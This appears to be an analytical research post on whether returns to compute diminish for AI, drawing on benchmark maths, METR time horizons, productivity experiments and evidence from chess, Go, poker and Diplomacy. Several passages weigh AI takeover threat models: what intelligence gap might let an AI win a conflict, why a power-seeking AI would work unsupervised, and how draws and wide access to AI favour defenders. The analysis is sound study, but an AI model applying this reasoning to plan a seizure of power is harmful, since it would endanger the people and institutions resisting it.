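Value is therefore a power law in compute, with exponent *kb*/ln 10. Returns diminish if the exponent is below 1 and increase if it is above 1. The exponent equals the base-ten logarithm of the factor by which value rises when compute increases tenfold.

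If ten times the compute always adds 10 points to a benchmark score, a thousandfold increase adds 30 points in every row of this table.

| Factor by which value rises with every 10 points | Exponent | Value after a thousandfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.04 | 1.3 times |
| 2 | 0.30 | 8 times |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1,000 times |
| 20 | 1.30 | 8,000 times |

Returns to compute diminish if value doubles with every 10-point gain on the benchmark, and increase if value rises twentyfold with each gain. The benchmark curve is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether returns are diminishing.

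The scale used for the score does not affect the result. If a tester doubles the number of points on the scale, *b* doubles, *k* halves and the exponent stays the same. Whether returns diminish depends only on how value changes with compute, so no answer to Felten's question about the natural measure of skill could settle the matter. However, the exponential form for value is an assumption. Value could also rise in proportion to the score, in which case returns to compute diminish severely, or it could jump once a system is good enough to do a job unsupervised and then stay flat.

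In chess, whether returns diminish depends on the kind of value being measured. If hardware and algorithms each improved by 60% a year, as Felten's figures suggest, their combined effect grew about 2.6-fold a year, while a program's odds against a fixed opponent grew 1.33-fold. The odds then rose roughly as the computing inputs raised to the power of 0.3. The readers who converted Elo ratings into odds were therefore right that the odds grew exponentially over time, but the returns to computing inputs were diminishing.

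Returns also depend on whether the prize is for winning a game or a match. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. Komodo's expected score in one game is 0.94. Ignoring draws, and assuming that games are independent, it would win a best-of-five match 99.8% of the time. Its odds are about 16 to 1 in a single game but about 500 to 1 in the match, because Carlsen would have to win three games. For a strong favourite, the odds of winning a best-of-five match rise with the cube of the odds in one game, and those of winning a best-of-seven match rise with the fourth power. An exponent of 0.3 for a single game therefore becomes about 0.9 for a best-of-five match and 1.2 for a best-of-seven match, so returns are increasing in the longer match. But a player who cares only about the trophy gains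 almost nothing when the chance of winning rises from 99.8% to 99.99%.

The formula also changes Felten's equation for self-improvement. He set the speed of improvement equal to a logarithm of intelligence, which amounts to treating an Elo-like score as a speed of research. If research speed instead rises exponentially with the score, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dI}{dT} \propto I^{\,p}$$

where *p* is the exponent from the formula. With *p* at 0.30, intelligence grows roughly as the 1.4th power of time, which is faster than Felten's *T* log *T* but far from explosive. With *p* at 1.30, it reaches infinity at a finite date, meaning that some physical limit must intervene before then. Chess ratings can't tell us the value of *p*, since they contain no information about the speed of research.

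Altman's claims in *Three Observations* fit the same framework. He holds that intelligence rises with the logarithm of resources and that its social and economic value is super-exponential, meaning that *k* grows as the score rises. These claims are consistent. Suppose the first tenfold increase in compute multiplies value by 2, and the next three multiply it by 4, 8 and 16. Returns diminish for the first three steps and increase from the fourth, when value first grows by a larger factor than compute. If Altman is right, returns to compute must eventually increase, which is why he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop.

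However, Altman's remaining observation makes this less attractive for an investor. He estimates that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, so a company has little time to profit from a new level before rivals can offer it cheaply. Much of the value then goes to customers, which may be excellent for society but wouldn't give the company much power over anyone.

### Hard problems and small advantages

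Another argument for diminishing returns comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For many problems, the best known exact methods require exponentially more work as the problem grows. If adding one item to a problem doubles the work, a thousand times the compute allows only about ten more items. Critics of AI risk arguments infer that a superhuman AI would solve only slightly larger problems than people do, earn only slightly greater rewards, and so have only slight effects on the world.

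Ramez Naam illustrated the argument with a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, the machine could design a successor only 1.4 times as intelligent as the original team, or about 70% as intelligent as itself. *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that the machine could make an equally intelligent machine by copying itself. Naam also seems to hold the amount of computing fixed. If each doubling of intelligence requires more computing than the last, progress slows for a designer with a fixed amount, but a designer who can obtain more may keep going.

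Gwern also notes that complexity results often concern exact answers to the worst possible cases, which people rarely need. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard example of a hard problem. Yet researchers have solved cases with up to 85,900 cities, and have found a route through 1,904,711 places that is within 0.0474% of the best possible length. Engineers can also change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor so that a robot doesn't need good vision. Even when difficulty grows at the same rate for two solvers, one can run thousands of times faster than the other.

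These points weaken the claim that difficulty itself keeps AI close to the human level. Gwern also objects to the inference that slightly better solutions bring only slightly greater rewards, and this objection matters more for how score relates to value. In a race, a lead of a fraction of a second wins the prize. A shipping company that removes the last 1–2% of waste from its routes gains a lot if its profit margin is only a few per cent. Small advantages also compound. An investor who earns 7% a year ends up with 60% more after 50 years than one who earns 6%.

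In all of these examples, being slightly ahead brings a large reward, but it is easy to think of cases where it doesn't. A household that plans a 1% shorter drive saves about 1% of its fuel. The shipping company's advantage disappears once its rivals buy the same software. Gwern says that any one of his objections destroys the argument from complexity, which seems right if the argument is supposed to prove that AI must be weak. Returns could still diminish in the activities that bring power, but showing this would require studying those activities.

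### IQ points per tenfold increase in compute

IQ looks like a better scale than a benchmark score because people have some sense of what it means. A rough calculation from 2026 converts benchmark scores into IQ points by comparing the widths of two S-curves. AI systems typically go from failing a benchmark to nearly mastering it as effective training compute grows about tenfold. On human IQ tests, the share of people who answer a given question correctly typically rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. Matching the two widths gives about 50 IQ points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, with a plausible range of 25 to 100.

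On this estimate, going from IQ 100 to IQ 1000 would take 18 tenfold increases in compute, and reaching an IQ of around 2000 would use all the computing capacity of the solar system. AI systems of the early 2030s might reach 300 to 500, at least in mathematics and programming. These figures seem to strongly support the view that intelligence requires too much compute for a runaway increase.

The conversion has several weaknesses. It compares a single question on an IQ test with a whole benchmark, whose mix of easy and hard questions widens the curve. Designers also choose that mix partly to keep models from mastering the test too quickly, so the width is partly a design choice. The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from TrackingAI, a project that gave models IQ questions that were kept offline. The best scores rose by about 15 to 20 points a year between early 2024 and mid-2026.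 Effective compute grew roughly tenfold a year, so the gain per tenfold increase was below even the lower end of the range. AI's uneven skills might explain part of the gap, since a model can be far ahead on some questions and fail others, but nobody has run the experiment that would separate these effects.

The extrapolation is even less reliable. An IQ score describes a person's rank among other people, fitted to a bell curve, and there is little good data above about 145. No one is known to have an IQ of 300, so the number has no established meaning. IQ doesn't track compute in people either, since two people 50 points apart don't have brains that differ tenfold in size or energy use.

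If IQ behaves like Elo, the winner of a conflict depends on the difference between the opponents' IQs, not the ratio. Imagine ten opponents with IQs of 100, 200, 300 and so on up to 1000. Each would reliably beat the one below and lose to the one above. An AI with an IQ of about 250 might then be able to take over the world, even though IQ 1000 is out of reach. Going from 100 to 250 would take three tenfold increases in compute at the central estimate, or about three years at recent rates.

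It is reasonable to treat differences between scores as decisive on a logarithmic scale, but no measurements of conflict support the claim that a 100-point lead is enough to win. The claim assumes that the more intelligent side can choose to fight where thinking matters most. An opponent who controls the electricity supply can take away that choice. Models of contests that include each side's resources as well as its skill can help estimate how much such advantages offset intelligence.

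### Perplexity as a shared measure

Pretraining loss, which OpenAI proposed as a shared measure in November 2026, doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test questions. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives perplexity, which can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. If OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the company's mathematical model. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI abilities come from prediction and that developers should use it to inform shared safety standards. A week later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems may become, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

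Loss is a cleaner measure than a benchmark score, but it too can be expressed in other units. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains how to convert it into the length of text a model can write before an ideal judge can tell that the author isn't human. The evidence the judge gains from each token is, on average, about equal to the model's loss above the unavoidable minimum. If the judge needs odds of 100 to 1, which is 4.6 units of evidence, a model with 0.1 units of excess loss can write about 46 tokens, and one with 0.01 can write about 460. Doubling the length requires halving the excess loss, which takes about 90 times the compute under the 2022 scaling law. Liu calculated that a scaled-up GPT able to write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of global economic output.

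OpenAI had its mathematical model within three years, which shows how misleading a cost estimate can be when it is for the wrong achievement. The model doesn't refute Liu's arithmetic, because a mathematician who wants a proof doesn't care whether an ideal judge could identify its author.

OpenAI's figures also match poorly with other signs of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same loss, despite being nearly three years apart. Most of what changed between them came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. GPT-4o has nearly the same loss as o3 but a much lower capability score. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gap in capability to reinforcement learning.

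According to overfeed.news, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. The forecast is bold, because people knew so little in advance about which abilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted it. The curve itself is also in some doubt. Cotra and Denain describe how OpenAI measured loss on a small set of text from its own codebase, and newer models train more heavily on code. Ord suspects that the sudden improvement in 2026 is partly an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

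Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but sees two problems with using it as a limit, besides the gains it misses. Developers can shift the number by changing how they train the model or format the test, and a cap would push them toward reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to track several quantities instead, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is closer to a measure of results than loss or a test score.

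Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would remain if perplexity were capped. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted their scores on Epoch AI's index to their perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. Measuring perplexity on web text instead of code made little difference, which eases Ord's worry somewhat for these models. Ivanov concludes that, if closed models behave the same way, progress under a cap would continue at no less than half its current speed, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%.

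But gaining half the points does not necessarily mean gaining half the value. If value doubles with every 10 points on the index, 6.9 points raise it by 61% in a year and 13.3 points raise it by 151%, so the capped developers keep about 40% of the first year's gain in value. If value rises twentyfold with every 10 points, they keep about 13%.

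## Do higher scores bring matching gains in real work?

Researchers have begun to measure how much a better benchmark score is worth in paid work. They have estimated the length of tasks that AI systems can finish on their own, compared test results with employers' standards, and timed workers who used models of different sizes.

### How accuracy per step limits the length of a task

Suppose that a task has many steps, that one mistake ruins it, and that a system gets each step right with probability *p* regardless of what happened before. Its chance of completing *n* steps is *p* to the power *n*. The number of steps *H* at which that chance has fallen to *s* is

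$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With *s* at 50%, the formula gives these lengths:

| Accuracy per step | Steps at a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Each tenfold cut in a system's per-step error rate lets it complete tasks about ten times as long, so raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% could turn a system that needs checking every few minutes into one that works alone for hours.

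*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests make progress look slower than it is. As a model's accuracy per step rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and then 98%, the length of task it can complete half the time doubles with each rise, from 1 step to 32. The gains in accuracy shrink from 21 points to 2, so a chart of accuracy seems to level off while task length keeps doubling.

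The formula relates task length to accuracy, however, not to compute. If ten times the compute halves the error rate, the model can complete tasks twice as long, but returns to compute still diminish, because task length grows as compute to the power 0.3. Returns increase only if ten times the compute cuts the error rate more than tenfold. The slopes Ord measured for OpenAI's o1 on a mathematics competition are too shallow for that. If they held at high accuracy, the model could complete tasks about four times as long with ten times the inference compute, and about twice as long with ten times the reinforcement learning compute.

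### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether models fail at long tasks even when the tasks require no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models came from the open-weight families Qwen3 and Gemma3 and had between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters. They answered without writing out any reasoning.

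All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A model that stayed 99% accurate on each turn would have had about a 50% chance of completing 69. Larger models lasted longer, and the benefit of size didn't seem to shrink, but each model family had at most four sizes, too few to establish a scaling law.

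Accuracy fell during the task partly because of the models' own earlier mistakes. The researchers edited the record of past answers to contain a chosen share of errors, and the higher that share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect when the record had no errors, did worse when it had some. One likely reason is that pretraining teaches models to predict likely continuations, and a text full of mistakes probably continues with more of them.

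Reasoning models didn't have this problem. Qwen3 models that think before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers in the conversation were wrong or right. Thinking also greatly increased how many numbers a model could add up in a single reply. Without thinking first, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large models, couldn't reliably add more than six. Among reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120 with an 80% success rate, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the steps were independent, these results would imply 99.81% accuracy per step for Gemini and 99.99% for GPT-5, so a gap of under 0.2 points would produce an eighteenfold difference in how many numbers they could add.

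A spreadsheet can add these numbers without error, so the experiment is useful only as a test of reliability. Sinha and colleagues call improvement on this test necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Their scoring also treats every mistake as final. Programmers can usually find and fix their mistakes, so the formula may be too pessimistic about work that allows corrections.

### METR's time horizons

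METR's tasks are closer to real work, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR uses them to calculate an AI agent's time horizon. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt most of the tasks, and METR uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. The agent then tries each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate at each task length, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the time horizon indicates how hard a task is for people, not how long the agent works.

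The results don't fit the assumption of independent steps. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an even chance of success, an agent would succeed six times out of six on only one task in 64. Many of GPT-5's failures therefore came from consistent weaknesses on particular tasks, so reducing random errors would not have fixed them.

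Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another departure from the formula. He re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, whereas if errors were independent, an agent that completed 95% of two-minute tasks would complete only 46% of half-hour ones. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty did rise steadily. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

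Time horizons have nonetheless grown quickly. METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January and estimated that time horizons had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 and every 130.8 days since 2023. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about five months on a separate set of machine-learning problems, though a language model estimated how long the problems would take people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November with much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

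The growth rate is better established than the time horizons themselves. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of the tasks were hard enough to test the model's limits, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every time horizon by a factor of 2.3.

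These trends plot time horizons against dates, so they don't directly measure returns to compute. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, which allows a rough conversion. If the time horizon doubles every 196.5 days, 130.8 days or 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 3.6, 6.9 or 10 a year. It would then rise as effective compute to the power of 0.56, 0.84 or 1.0. At the fastest rate, returns don't diminish. However, the growth of effective compute is uncertain, and newer agents may use more compute per task than the estimate allows for, which would lower the exponents.

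### Passing the test and doing the job

SWE-bench tests whether an AI system can fix problems reported in real open-source software. A fix passes if it satisfies the project's automated tests. METR researchers studied whether the projects' maintainers would accept fixes that had passed. Maintainers rejected half of them for poor code quality or for ignoring a project's conventions, according to a brief online summary, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). Maintainers also reject a good deal of code written by people. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr explains that this is why METR wrote in its title that "many" passing fixes would be rejected, instead of "most", as suggested early on.

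If the same fraction of passing solutions is usable at every benchmark score, returns in usable work have the same shape as returns in scores. For example, if maintainers accept half of the passing fixes, doubling the pass rate from 40% to 80% also doubles the share of usable fixes, from 20% to 40%. The shapes differ only if the accepted fraction changes as models improve.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmark results and real work is growing. He compared benchmark results with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark time horizon was 33 times the internal figure for the same model at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. His ratios put the internal time horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. OpenAI's internal time horizon also grew much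 more slowly between June and October than METR's extrapolated trend would predict.

Naam's comparison has weaknesses. He converted scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons instead of using METR's own measurements, and four months is a short time to detect a trend. Also, as Naam discusses, no system can reach the 80% threshold if more than a fifth of the jobs that employees hand over are impossible as described. Even so, ratios of 33 and 41 are large enough that these problems probably don't explain the whole gap.

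Work that depends on judgement seems to account for much of the gap between benchmark scores and real work. Reinforcement learning is most effective when a computer can check the answer, and benchmarks tend to contain the same kind of task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks of a different kind from METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

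Epoch AI ran a similar trial with tasks from its own employees' work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This is good evidence that a leading score doesn't guarantee work of a professional standard. It is weaker evidence about returns, because a single pass mark doesn't show how much closer the newest models came to the standard than older ones did.

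Benchmarks can also underestimate AI, because testers often allow it far less work than a person would do. joelbkr, who works at METR, gives several examples. Each machine-learning problem in WeirdML would take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars, while running an agent costs a few dollars at most. In PaperBench, where the task is to reproduce published research, people scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. On METR's RE-Bench, a set of open-ended research engineering problems, staff expected the gains from repeated attempts to level off quickly, but scores kept rising with more attempts.

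The improvement on RE-Bench relied on the agent seeing its score after each attempt and keeping the best one. A single long attempt usually leveled off. Many employers have no such score, so someone would have to read twenty versions of a business plan to find the best. Extra attempts therefore help most on tasks with checkable answers, where AI is already strongest. They also cost money, and a reader of the post noted that keeping the best of many attempts gives logarithmic returns at most.

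### Workers who use better models

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), the Yale economist Ali Merali had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks, each with one of 13 language models or with no AI. A tenfold increase in training compute made translators 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations and their earnings per minute by 16.1%. At this rate, doubling earnings per minute would take about 44,000 times the compute. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others.

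A second experiment extended the method to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, whose tasks took 26 minutes on average. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) found that access to any of 13 models raised basic earnings per minute by 81%. Better models added fairly little beyond that. Participants took 8% less time with each year of model progress and about 6% less with each tenfold increase in training compute, though the compute estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero.

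Training compute improved the quality of work that models did alone, but not of work that people did with them. Graders with experience in each profession marked the work out of 7, excluding tasks that required outside tools. When the models worked alone, their average grade rose by 0.51 points with every tenfold increase in compute, and the best models scored above 6. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.3 with it, whichever model they had. They improved the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse, even though a grade of 5 or more would have doubled their pay.

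These grades are evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people with AI can generally keep up with AI working alone. Most participants came from an online recruitment site, and they had only one practice attempt with a plain chatbot, so experienced teams might do much better. But the result suggests that keeping people involved can lower the quality of the work, which would give employers a reason to let the AI work unsupervised.

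METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which a newer model helped participants much more than an older one. Participants were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of active work to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. However, the pilot covered only one task, which suited AI particularly well because a computer can measure a program's running time exactly.

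### From helping people to working alone

Some of these results let us estimate the exponent that links compute to value. Merali's figures use training compute, while the conversion for time horizons uses effective compute, so the comparison is rough.

| Output | Growth with ten times the compute | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of professionals using AI | 1.06 times | 0.03 |
| Translators' earnings per minute | 1.16 times | 0.06 |
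| Length of software task that AI completes alone | 3.6 to 10 times | 0.56 to 1.0 |

Returns diminish severely when AI assists a person, but only mildly or not at all when measured by the length of tasks AI can complete alone. The choice of measure explains part of the difference, since a system that handles tasks ten times as long isn't necessarily worth ten times as much. But the person also limits how much a better model can help. If a consultant spends half of a task reading, deciding and checking, even an instant and perfect AI can only halve the time.

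This limit disappears once an employer trusts the AI enough to stop checking its work. Output could then jump, because it would no longer depend on how fast a person reads. None of these experiments showed such a jump, and the results on judgement suggest that it will come first in work that a computer can check. An AI system trying to gain power would also work without human supervisors, so time horizons are more relevant to it than translators' earnings. But its plans would depend heavily on judgement and would face opponents trying to make them fail, while METR's software tasks have no opponents.

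## What do chess, Go and other games show?

Unlike METR's software tasks, board games have opponents, and every game ends in a clear result. Programs have played chess for more than sixty years, on computers of vastly different speeds. Researchers can therefore measure how much a program's chances against an opponent have improved with extra compute.

### Rating points per tenfold increase in compute

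Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of 31 chess programs, from Alex Bernstein's 1957 program for an IBM mainframe to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. They used results against people up to 2006. After that, programs were so much stronger than people that they used results from the World Computer Chess Championship, where programs play each other. They plotted each program's Elo rating against the logarithm of its computing power and fitted a straight line. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with 242 more Elo points. For 104 Go programs, the same method gave an increase of 246 points.

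A program with a tenfold advantage in compute leads its opponent by 242 rating points and can expect to score 80%. A hundredfold advantage gives 484 points and 94%, and a thousandfold advantage gives 726 points and 98.5%. Each tenfold increase multiplies the odds by about four, so the odds rise as roughly the 0.6th power of compute. Returns diminish, but much less severely than the straight line of ratings suggests. Felten's figures are nearly the same, at 245 points for each tenfold increase in hardware. The exponent falls to 0.3 only if better algorithms count as a second input.

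Thompson and colleagues report that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% of the variation in Go ratings. These percentages include some of the effect of better algorithms, because newer programs had both better algorithms and faster computers, and the fitted line used only compute. The remaining 12% in chess therefore doesn't measure how much algorithms contributed. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program running on a 1994 desktop computer would have matched Garry Kasparov, the world champion. IBM needed a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second to beat him in 1997. The engineers who built that machine, Deep Blue, had expected about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed, so the effect of compute alone may be somewhat smaller than 242 points.

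Experiments can separate the two causes by varying the compute and keeping the algorithm the same. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, did this with Hex, a game in which each player tries to be the first to connect their own two sides of the board. Jones used AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning a game through self-play, to train about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying the networks' size and length of training. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points.

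| Game | Elo points per tenfold compute | Expected score with ten times the compute | Exponent linking odds to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 | 80% | 0.6 |
| Go | 246 | 80% | 0.6 |
| Hex | 500 | 95% | 1.25 |

In Hex, then, returns measured in odds don't diminish. Jones gives a more memorable version of the rule: a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time. That would make the odds proportional to compute, a gain of 400 Elo points per tenfold increase. Independent attempts improve the odds at the same rate, which Liu and colleagues used as their benchmark for agents. Jones suggests that a Hex program might act as if it had a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, with the side that draws the better strategy winning, but acknowledges that this explanation may fit the results only by coincidence.

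Other games follow the same pattern, with exceptions. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports that Elo rises with the logarithm of compute in Connect Four and Pentago. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that playing strength in checkers and Oware, a seed-sowing game, rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The largest networks were more accurate on common late-game positions but less accurate on the early positions that matter more. Oware networks trained with different settings achieved higher ratings, so the original networks had not reached perfect play. More compute can therefore fail to improve play, although changing the training settings seems to have helped here.

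If two programs use the same method and follow these curves, the result depends on the ratio of their compute. A program with ten times its rival's compute has the same advantage whether the rival's budget is $1 million or $1 billion. Diminishing returns raise the cost of maintaining that advantage without shrinking it. A human opponent is worse off than a rival program because human skill changes slowly. A chess program that starts out equal to the human champion would need 1,000 times as much compute to reach an expected score of 98.5% against the champion.

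### Small advantages in long matches

A longer match makes the program with more compute more likely to win. The same effect appears in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, where Komodo's 94% score per game against Carlsen becomes a 99.8% chance of winning a best-of-five match. If we ignore draws and assume games are independent, a program with ten times its opponent's compute wins 80% of single games and 94% of best-of-five matches, so the longer match helps it as much as another tenfold increase in compute would help in a single game. With only twice the compute, a chess program should win about 60% of single games but about 98% of 101-game matches.

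Gwern similarly argues that a player who chooses slightly better moves throughout a game is almost certain to win. Strategy in business or war also consists of many decisions, so a modest advantage in judgement could accumulate in the same way.

But this works only if the stronger side can continue after an early loss. A group that gets one attempt to seize power, with a 60% chance of success, has a 40% chance of failing and may lose everything if it does. Repetition also favours the side that is stronger overall, including in money, weapons and allies, which may not be the more intelligent side.

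### Draws and perfect play

In noughts and crosses, anyone who has learned a few rules can force a draw against any opponent, however intelligent, so extra skill is useless beyond that point. The same is true of a version of chess played on a 5×5 board, although the rules for forcing a draw are much harder to find. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) gives a complete strategy for each side that guarantees at least a draw.

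Nobody has solved full-sized chess, but it shows signs of the same limit. According to *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026), elite players draw up to about 65–75% of their games and the best engines draw 95%. In a 100-game match in 2017, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then the leading engine, with 28 wins and 72 draws. That is a score of 64%, equivalent to a lead of 100 Elo points. *Truth From Zero* (2017) notes that Stockfish had to play without its usual opening book and with a fixed minute for each move, so the true gap was probably smaller.

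Ken Regan estimated a rating ceiling of about 3600 by comparing players' ratings with the errors in their moves and extrapolating to a player who makes none. Many people consider this too low. The chess news site ChessBase printed a chatbot's summary of Friedel's argument in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, which puts an essentially unbeatable machine at roughly 4000. Some lists already rate the chess engine Stockfish at 3700. That doesn't necessarily refute Regan, because engines earn such ratings mostly against other engines, and a point on their scale may not equal a point on the human one.

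Whichever of these ceilings is right, returns to compute in chess run out only after the best human has almost no chance of winning. A perfect player should score about 98.4% against Carlsen at his peak if the maximum rating is 3600, and 99.8% if it is 4000. At the historical rate for chess, a program as good as Carlsen would need about three tenfold increases in compute to reach the lower ceiling and between four and five to reach the higher one.

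Larger games leave more room to play better than humans. In Jones's experiments, each extra row and column on the Hex board added about 500 Elo points to the gap between random and perfect play, and multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Thompson and colleagues put Stockfish 665 points above Carlsen's peak in chess, and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, 1,335 points above Shin Jinseo, the leading human Go player. This comparison is rough because chess and Go ratings come from different groups of players. But it fits Matt Clancy's suggestion, in an online discussion of AlphaZero, that chess may be too constrained for radically new ideas and that superintelligence could gain more power in more open settings. The world is far more open than a Go board, but it may also contain problems like noughts and crosses, where thinking harder doesn't help.

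Draws also matter because a group attempting a takeover has to win, while the defenders may only have to avoid losing. In correspondence chess, where players take days over a move and may generally consult engines, draws became so common that Elo ratings gave little useful information about who was stronger. The sport's governing body commissioned a new rating system in 2021, as *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) describes. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) finds a smaller increase in draws in ordinary tournament chess after September 2020, when a free engine about 130 points stronger than its predecessor came out. In 36 of the next 38 months, the share of draws was higher than in any month before the pandemic. The engine may not be the cause, because the study had no data on which players used it and the pandemic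 disrupted tournaments at the same time.

Correspondence chess suggests that superhuman skill gives little advantage when both sides have access to it. This supports wide access to AI as a defence, at least in games that can end in a draw. The people on each side may still contribute little. Gwern notes that by 2018, human advice no longer improved the best Go programs, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people working with AI will match AI alone.

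### Hidden cards, negotiation and speed

Poker players, unlike chess and Go players, have to act on incomplete information because they can't see their opponents' cards. In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals at two-player no-limit poker. Luck affects individual hands so much that the organisers arranged 120,000 of them to get a convincing result. A successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019 after training that would have cost about $150 at cloud prices. Hidden information therefore makes an advantage take longer to show, but it doesn't protect the weaker player over a long contest. Pluribus's low training cost also shows that a large advantage over people need not be expensive once someone finds the right algorithm.

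Diplomacy adds negotiation. Seven players make private promises, which they can break, and then reveal their moves simultaneously. In 2022 Meta's Cicero played 40 online games, mostly unrecognised as a program, and scored more than twice the human players' average. It ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. This result is strong, but far short of the engines' dominance in chess. A player who gets ahead in Diplomacy needs allies and gives the others a reason to unite against them, which limits how far skill alone can take anyone.

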